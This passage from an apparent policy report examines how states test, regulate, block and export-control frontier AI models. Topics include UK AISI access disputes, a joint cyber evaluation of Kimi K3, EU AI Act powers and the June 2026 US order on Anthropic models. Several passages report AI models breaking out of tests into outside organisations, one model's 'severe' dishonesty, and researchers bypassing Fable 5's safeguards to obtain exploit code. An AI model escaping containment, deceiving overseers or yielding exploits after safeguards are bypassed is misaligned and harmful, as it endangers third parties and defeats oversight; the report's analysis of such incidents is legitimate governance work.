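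AISI cannot threaten developers with the penalty S from the bargaining model. Developers gain something from giving it access, since skilled testers may find a dangerous flaw before customers or criminals do, and the testing is a fairly small burden on them. The arrangement is therefore stable until somebody makes cooperation more burdensome.

Over the summer, the American government took a growing interest in who received new models. In June, White House officials indicated there was "zero chance" of exempting Britain from the order on Anthropic's models (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Officials met technology executives on 4 August to settle a security review for advanced models before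 release. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) noted that the review would not cover open-weight models. The resulting framework was voluntary, and the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check it for terms on sharing models with allies.

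Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave access only to approved American organisations. The model has relaxed safeguards and is meant for cybersecurity and the life sciences. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the UK's AISI out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same week, after AISI had tested it.

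Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Washington wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before allies received the models. A senior official added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

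Mythos 5.1 is the only model that the reports firmly identify as withheld. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the White House's request with three models launched on 22 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but other accounts refer only to new models in general. Butcher writes that the request came in September and prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But the model launched on 1 September with access already limited to American organisations, so Anthropic may instead have been following the standing policy that the American official described.

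Anthropic seems unlikely to have excluded AISI in retaliation for embarrassing it, though the timing raises the possibility. AISI had published its first report on Mythos 5's misconduct on 4 August, four weeks before the launch. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had neither explained the exclusion nor linked it to those findings. But in October, Anthropic published its own study of the incident alongside AISI's and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". A standing American policy of testing first would also explain the exclusion.

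On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that AISI could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher, relaying the story, credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account in The Straits Times, treats the change as part of a softer American line on AI safety. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Neither account quotes an American official on the reason for the reversal, and Trump's representatives had not answered Reuters when it published. Lobbying is therefore the only specific cause reported, and the story reflects well on the minister credited with it. American agencies may also have finished with the models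 they wanted to see first.

The September and October reports differ on what Washington had asked for. According to the September report, American testers were to examine models before British ones, while the October report has developers not sharing models with AISI at all before release. The two requests have the same effect if the American review lasts until launch day. If it ends sooner, the September request leaves AISI time to test before release, which might explain why it could test GPT-6 Astra then but not Mythos 5.1.

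### The joint test of Kimi K3

A few weeks before the dispute, AISI and CAISI had jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from China, the other supplier state. Its developer, Moonshot AI, released it on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes issued their assessment on 23 July and updated it on 12 August.

The testers assessed only Kimi K3's hacking ability, in two ways. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns points for how far it gets, from triggering a crash up to running any code on the target. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave Kimi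 K3 ten attempts.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (strongest open-weight model in June) | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks in which the model could run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The American ExploitBench score comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 completed the full simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access. The simulation had no active defenders, and the American models ran without the safeguards customers encounter, so the results compare raw abilities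 rather than products on sale. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is also based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

The joint assessment probably does not show what open weights do for auditors, because the testers apparently used a hosted copy of Kimi K3. The assessment came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights and describes their release as still to come. AISI wrote in its own July study that it intended to test Kimi K3 "once its weights are publicly released". The joint assessment does not name the service the testers used, but it says the "hosting setup" restricted them to a selection of tests. They still learned a lot, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. With a better-guarded model, they would have needed the developer's help to get similar results.

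AISI's tests of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are better evidence for the value of open weights. AISI did not use the developers' own services, so neither developer could refuse access or change the model during the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but it complied after AISI repeated the request a few times. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on the simulated network would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, compared with $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. A much smaller institute could afford that if it had the staff to design the tests.

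However, auditors who rely on published weights get them late. AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, so testing them shows roughly what the best closed models could do months ago. Published weights also can't be recalled if a test finds a danger. Kimi K3 was first released eleven days before the deadline for publishing its weights. The two governments used that time to measure the danger, but neither had the authority to make Moonshot delay publication.

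### Whether expertise buys lasting access

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies. Britain's experience in September supports them. As far as the reports show, a request was enough to get Anthropic to comply, and AISI had no legal claim to press. A British statute would have strengthened AISI's position but not settled the matter, because Anthropic would then have had to choose between two governments, and the American one can do it far more harm.

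The more hopeful view is that AISI has skills the US government wants to keep access to. AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, and CAISI has published a joint assessment with it. American testing also depends on agreements with developers, which officials renegotiated and extended to Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI is stretched and has reasons to welcome an experienced partner. The reversal came 17 days after the request became public, and Britain made no visible concession for it. The day after the Telegraph's story, Narayan was due to give a speech saying that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves.

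But AISI had the same expertise in September, and the joint assessment was only weeks old when Anthropic left the institute out. Expertise may have shortened the exclusion, but it did not prevent it. The reported reversal came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. If open-weight models match closed models' hacking abilities after four to seven months, and AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 during those 40 days, its testers lost between a fifth and a third of the time available to prepare. AISI cautions that the lag may be different for the newest models.

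AISI's skills could also become less valuable to Washington, or the staff who have them could leave. As American agencies do more of their own testing, they will need British help less. The partnership has also become more political. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the American centre, which the article calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, now report informally to a White House office. In London, AISI could lose its bargaining position through resignations alone, because that position depends on its staff. Koopman reports that several AISI employees have been signed off work with stress.

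Britain's access looks resilient but not secure, and other countries may get less. AISI cannot fine a developer or take a model off the market, and its findings help American companies fix their products and American officials understand them. This makes it easy to restore AISI's access. A regulator that used the same tests to ban a model or justify a billion-dollar fine would be asking developers for evidence against themselves, and Washington would have a much stronger reason to tell them to refuse.

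## Fines, orders and bans on foreign models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and access from companies that make general-purpose AI models, order them to change or withdraw a model, and fine them. The EU's AI Act covers any "provider" that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer with all its staff and servers in California is therefore covered if it sells its model in Lisbon.

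A company from outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it, under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. This gives officials a contact in the EU, but the representative may have little to do with the model. Some are specialist firms that represent several developers and have no engineers of their own or servers to inspect.

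### The powers, from a letter to a withdrawal

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Article 91, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets it ask for documents the Act already requires providers to keep, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. Every provider must keep technical documentation. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk", must also evaluate and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The company or its representative must answer by the deadline set in the request. The company's location hardly matters, because it can send documents by email, but the Commission has to rely on the company's own account of itself.

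Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents leave compliance in doubt or when it is investigating a systemic risk, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The Act itself mentions access to source code and access through an API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, also allows access to the model's weights, the servers that host it and, in the English wording on EUR-Lex, "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't see what the evaluators ask.

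On paper, that is nearly all the access an auditor could want, and unlike the British institute's access, it doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. Evaluators could do most of the work remotely from Brussels, but someone in America would still have to give them access. The Commission cannot seize a server in Virginia, and if the US government told a developer to refuse, the Commission could only punish the developer for refusing.

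Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request. Oddly, the compliance clause omits Article 55, which contains the duties on the most dangerous models. To order new safeguards, the Commission must therefore first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". The withdrawal clause requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, though the EU's courts would probably ask why the Commission had skipped the milder step. The Commission can also accept a developer's commitments and make them binding.

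The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and the Commission has made a preliminary finding of a breach.

A market ban applies in Europe, so the Commission can impose one without access to the laboratory. The ban still depends on the developer obeying it, because Article 93 applies only to providers. If a developer refused and went on serving Europeans over the internet, the Commission could fine it, but would probably need other laws to make network operators block the service.

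Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, so the €15m figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500m. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act, withholding information or giving false information, refusing access, or ignoring an order under Article 93. A breach of Article 55 is enough, so the Commission could fine a company for poor risk management without testing its model. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

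Collecting the money is a separate problem, because American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties. The Commission would have to collect from the company's European subsidiaries and bank accounts, or rely on the company's wish to keep selling in Europe. The largest developers have both offices and customers there. A small developer with neither could ignore the fine if it was willing to give up the European market.

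### The first four months

The Commission prepared for enforcement while two AI accidents were in the news. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said on 31 July that its models had got into three other organisations during tests. The Commission was already in talks with both companies that day, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission also announced a 38-person enforcement team for the AI Office, where about 40 of 140 staff had been working on AI safety in June, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe.

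Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in dealings with the AI Office, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission did not say who had received the requests. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some providers had not received one because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

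Other reports date the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic to October, including Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Virkkunen spoke publicly about the requests on 9 and 14 October. The August and October dates could both be right if the August letters went to other developers and the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic only after talks with them had fallen short. The AI Office had judged the documents the two companies provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. But Virkkunen also said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which would be an odd description of a list without OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies may instead have received the August letters, and the press only learned of it in October.

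The early requests covered computer security, outside evaluation of models and how developers monitor their use. Officials asked, for example, whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also lists copyright. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

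Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 25 November that each company had received two requests and replied to both, according to 黃 (2026), *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*, on a Taiwanese news site. He would not say how many incidents there had been. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information", the first of its powers, and was assessing the answers. By 6 December it had not found a breach or imposed a fine, and no report describes an order to withdraw a model.

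Four months is too short to call that a failure. The Commission opened its first investigations of Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act in March 2024 and did not fine them until April 2025. The slow start could reflect the normal pace of enforcement or fear of American retaliation, and the public record is not yet enough to tell which.

The Commission's powers may have had some effect before they began in August. Anthropic had turned down a meeting about its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, citing short notice. In May, Regnier said the Commission would ensure it received access "if needed" once its powers began, IAPP reported. By June, Anthropic had offered the agency access. The company may have had other reasons, but the approaching deadline made refusal less attractive.

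Developers have also complied with less burdensome duties. According to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), Anthropic said that future Claude models would put a hidden watermark in their text to comply with the Act, while OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data. The bargaining model predicts compliance when the burden is light, but these examples are weaker evidence about how developers will respond to more burdensome rules.

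On 14 October, the day Virkkunen spoke in Dublin about the European Commission's requests, the US Federal Trade Commission sent its own demands to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). American investigators can pursue witnesses and records in the companies' home country, but the AI Office can't.

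### Whether the Act covers a model still in the laboratory

If the Commission opens proceedings, the first dispute will probably be over whether the Act applies. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market (reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*). Both accidents happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He added that it would be a stretch to treat an escape during development as putting a system into service.

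An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The break-in affected some of Hugging Face's European customers. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares the escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Placing a product on the market normally means supplying it, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell advanced models in Europe, so the Commission could say they already had this duty. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. According to the Commission's published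 Q&A, providers must also notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty begins before release.

Scannell's side can reply that the duties in Article 55 attach to particular models, and that a model still in testing doesn't meet the definition, even if another model is already on sale. The preamble partly supports each side. It says that the duties should not apply to a model used only for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and that people's rights are unaffected. If a break-in exposed Europeans' data, the second condition might not be met. But a preamble only guides interpretation and cannot override an exemption in the articles themselves.

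The Commission's chances therefore depend a lot on whether the company later released the escaped model in Europe. If it did, officials can ask how the company assessed the model's risks before release and use the accident as evidence that the assessment was poor, without claiming authority over the test itself. If the model never went on sale, the Commission would need the broader reading of the Act. OpenAI apparently notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to an earlier Euractiv headline, but a cautious company might do that without accepting that the Act applied.

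Even the official's reading would leave a large gap, because it covers laboratory conduct only after something has gone wrong in Europe. A developer could repeat the same careless test many times without consequences, as long as nothing escaped the laboratory or all the victims were outside Europe. And if Scannell is right, a developer could keep its most dangerous model for internal use, beyond the Act's reach, and sell Europeans a safer product that the model helped build.

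### Duties that rest on a developer's word

The Act's strictest duties also depend on what developers choose to report. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, but the developer counts them and notifies the Commission. The developer also runs the safety tests and is usually the first to know whether an incident was serious enough to report. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other campaign groups complain that the most demanding obligations rest on "self-declarations", and ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results.

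That complaint has support from the Commission's own advisers. In October its Scientific Panel of independent experts told Virkkunen that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Euronews. The Act punishes false statements, and the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These measures should help most against lies, because an employee who sees a false figure can report it. They help less if a company tested badly or never looked for a danger, since there may be no false statement to expose.

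Article 92 already provides the remedy, and the open letter asks the Commission to use it. An evaluation with access to weights and internal systems would show whether a developer's test results are reliable. It would also show whether the AI Office has enough qualified staff to do this work, which is uncertain given the size of its team. Until then, a developer deciding how honestly to report its results won't know whether the AI Office can check them.

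### Binding law outside the EU

Few other middle powers have even this much legal authority. The survey of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues found that sixteen address at least three of its four topics: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Eleven address all four, but only five have more than one provision on each. Most of these provisions are strategy and guidance, and three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. They are laws on other subjects, such as online content or banking, that also apply to AI.

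South Korea has the most developed AI statute outside the EU. Its AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label realistic artificial images and sound. Those responsible for models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for monitoring and responding to accidents. A large foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local agent. A company counts as large if, for example, it has worldwide sales above one trillion won (about $700m) or a million daily users in Korea.

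This duty to assess risks is close to what the EU requires of developers, but Schwab and colleagues don't count it as a binding duty to evaluate models, presumably because they distinguish assessing risks from testing a model. The Korean law can require a company to explain how it manages risk, but it doesn't specify which tests the company must run.

The penalties are the law's weak point. The science ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order a company to stop or correct it, but the maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. In the bargaining model, a developer facing a fine that small would not obey even the cheapest rule in the example. Companies may still comply to protect their reputation or keep Korean ministries as customers. Japan's AI law of 2025 has no fines and relies on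 guidance and publicity.

Korea's privacy law is much stronger, with fines of up to 3% of a company's turnover. That fits a pattern in the survey, where four-fifths of the bodies governing general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting AI laws with some of the survey's most demanding duties on providers, and Brazil and Chile are also legislating. For now, though, a middle power that wants to act quickly against a foreign model will probably use a law not written for AI.

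### Countries that blocked a chatbot

Several countries have used such laws to block a foreign AI service.

| Service and country | Law used | Duration | Developer's response | Main leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | EU privacy law | Four weeks | Switched off the service, then changed its privacy information and age checks | Virtual private networks (VPNs) |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | EU privacy law | No end date set | Denied that EU law applied | Published weights and copies hosted by others |
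| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Korean privacy law | Ten weeks | Paused downloads and changed its privacy terms | Website and installed apps |
| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | Rules on online content | Three weeks | Promised safeguards | VPNs and changed network settings |
| Grok in Malaysia, 2026 | Communications law | 12 days | Promised safeguards | VPNs and changed network settings |

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, acted first. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI cut off Italian users itself, offered refunds to subscribers and restored the service on 28 April after making changes. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15m, which the company called disproportionate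 and challenged in court.

People in Italy began getting round the country's ban on ChatGPT within days. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Italian interest in tools for getting round blocks rose at the same time. Programmers are better at using such tools than most people, so the study probably overstates how much of the ordinary public got round the ban.

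OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, which made it easier for Italy to act. Under EU privacy law, a company with a European headquarters deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it is based, while a foreign developer with no European base can face action from every national privacy regulator at once. OpenAI later made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users, and Ireland's regulator took the lead.

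By contrast, when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025 what data its chatbot collected, the company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data two days after announcing its questions. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its main models, and American cloud companies were soon offering their own copies. The order did not affect those copies because it covered DeepSeek's handling of personal data, not the safety of the model.

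DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea than with Italy over the same kind of complaint. It admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, suspended new downloads in mid-February and returned in late April with revised terms. It is unclear why DeepSeek complied in South Korea but not in Italy. Compliance may have been less of a burden in South Korea because the country let existing users keep using the app throughout and offered a clear way to resume downloads.

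The blocks on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, concerned harm that anybody could see. Around the start of 2026, people used it to make sexualised images of real women and of children, and many of them spread on Musk's social network, X. Indonesia cut off access on 10 January under rules that forbid online services to carry prohibited content. Malaysia followed the next day, after its regulator had sent two notices and received replies that relied mainly on user reports of abuse. The Philippines imposed a shorter block the same month. All three restored access after promises of better safeguards.

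Grok's account on X posted that the Malaysian block was "pretty lightweight" and easy to avoid with a VPN or a change of settings. This was broadly correct, because the block worked partly through the domain name system (DNS), which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and a user can switch to another DNS provider in a minute or two.

On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, and would block such images in places where they were illegal. The Southeast Asian blocks may have contributed to this decision, but British and Californian authorities opened investigations in the same week, and those may have mattered more to X. A filter that applies only in certain places is also an easy concession for X to make.

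No country in the table blocked a service that its hospitals or ministries could not do without. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy acted, and Indonesians who lost Grok could use half a dozen other chatbots. The developers' concessions covered privacy terms, age checks and image filters. No country has yet used a block to change how a foreign company trains or tests a frontier model. A government that tried would have to hold out much longer, against a company with much more to lose by agreeing, while blocking a model that its own economy might depend on.

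### Data centres on home soil

Controls on data centres are harder to evade than a block on a web address. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues proposed using the companies that rent out computing power as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. These companies could secure models and data against theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify that customers follow the rules, and cut off those that do not. The US Commerce Department had proposed a version of the record-keeping in January 2024, in a rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their large training runs.

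The idea works because large training runs are hard to hide. A run of 10^26 operations on Nvidia's H100 chips, at a typical 40% of their full speed, would occupy 30,000 chips for a little over three months. A cloud company would notice such a customer even if it never looked at the customer's data. A government could require every data centre in its territory to report such a run, and to stop it if the developer had not filed a safety plan. It could enforce this without finding the developer's managers or waiting for a foreign court, because the building, the power supply and the local staff are all within its jurisdiction.

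Frontier developers do most of their training outside any given middle power, and a developer who disliked one country's reporting rule could rent compute in another. Countries are competing to attract data centres, so few will want to be the first to adopt such a rule.

Inference is spread more widely than training, because developers like to keep some servers near their customers and some customers insist that their data stay in the country. A government could order the operator of a local data centre to stop running a banned model. This would affect a bank or hospital with a contract for local service, which a block on web addresses might miss. But the developer could still serve ordinary users from a neighbouring country, with a delay most of them would hardly notice. The cloud company would also struggle to tell which model was running, because a few hundred busy chips look much the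 same whether the model is banned or permitted, and cloud companies promise customers not to read their data. Heim and colleagues also noted this conflict with privacy, which is worse for inference than for training because the workload is smaller and more ordinary.

Foreign ownership of data centres also complicates enforcement. If Amazon or Microsoft owns the data centre, an order to disconnect an American developer goes to another American company, which may have invested in that developer and may face contrary instructions from Washington. The local managers would probably obey a lawful order, since they live in the country and could be taken to court there. The parent company might then be less willing to build another data centre in the country.

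Cloud companies may be most useful for enforcing rules on open-weight models, which regulators cannot control through the developer once the weights are released. Italy could not recall DeepSeek's weights, but it could have forbidden data centres in Italy to offer them as a service. Such an order would stop most businesses from running the largest open-weight models for many users, because they don't own enough chips, though people could still run small models on home computers. The order would need a legal basis other than DeepSeek's treatment of personal data.

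### Harm from models run abroad

Even a block that nobody could evade would only stop people inside the country from using the model. After Indonesia blocked Grok, somebody in another country could still have used it to digitally undress an Indonesian woman in a photograph and posted the result where her neighbours would see it. An Indonesian court could punish the person who posted it, if it could find them, and the government could order X to remove the picture, but neither would have prevented the person from making it.

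The same applies to more serious dangers. If the Commission withdrew a model with strong hacking abilities from the EU, European companies would lose a tool for finding their own security weaknesses, while a criminal elsewhere could still use the model to attack them. A ban on sales would also not have kept OpenAI's models out of Hugging Face, because a model can escape from a test whether or not it has customers. The threat of a ban might have made OpenAI more careful beforehand, but once the ban was in force, the Commission could no longer have used that threat.

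## How a supplier state can cut off access: the June 2026 order

A country can block a chatbot only within its own borders, but the developer's home government can cut off access everywhere. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off worldwide the same day. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

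### From the launch to the withdrawal

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers blocked most requests connected with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Allied governments had reason to expect access to Mythos. According to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), Anthropic had announced less than two weeks before the order that it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen countries.

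Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, issued the order in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report appears in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Under American export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States, or any company incorporated elsewhere. The order therefore covered both a bank in Toronto and many of Anthropic's own researchers in California.

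Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and no time to build one, so it disabled both models for Americans too. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The same day, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

The concern had started with Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the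 government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic thought the flaw was too small to justify withdrawing the model.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and the organisations listed in an annex from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The annex listed more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and their foreign employees could also use the model. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick kept the right to change the licence requirement if circumstances changed, and to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.

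He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day for users everywhere. Mythos 5 took longer. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it had restored the model only to approved American organisations and was still discussing access for foreign partners with the US government.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted similar limits without an order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected them to approve customers one by one. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was acting at the government's request and did not want the process to become "the long-term default".

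CAISI, the American testing body, then examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. A source told reporters this was a green light from the administration, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official was right about the law, because an executive order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licensing of new models. But OpenAI received its request soon after Lutnick had shut down the models of a competitor that, by Sacks's account, had just refused a request.

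The OpenAI limits were milder for foreign customers, who waited 13 days for a product they had never used. Anthropic's foreign customers lost a product they had already begun to build into their work.

### The legal basis

Lutnick's first letter was an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, even if the published rules do not require one. They are confidential and take effect at once, without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had earlier used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

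The letter cited two legal provisions, one of which is section 744.22 of the export regulations. As published by BIS, it allows such a letter where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up with military intelligence in China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other listed countries. It also requires officials to review licence applications with a presumption of denial. If they had applied that presumption to Fable 5, Anthropic would have had to overcome it before providing the model to, for example, a hospital in Lyon.

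The other provision comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department can impose interim controls, for instance by telling a company that it needs a licence, according to the text reproduced by LegalFix. The same section provides for a notice and comment period when the government identifies such technologies. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it.

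The claim that using a model over the internet is an export was new. Export law normally covers goods that leave the country and technology that someone hands over. It also covers "deemed exports", where a company releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives neither technology nor source code. They send a question to Anthropic's servers and get an answer, while the model's weights stay on the servers.

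BIS itself had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House also seemed to think the department lacked power over remote access, since it passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to it. Even the January 2025 export rule, which the Trump administration withdrew, covered a model's weights but not its use.

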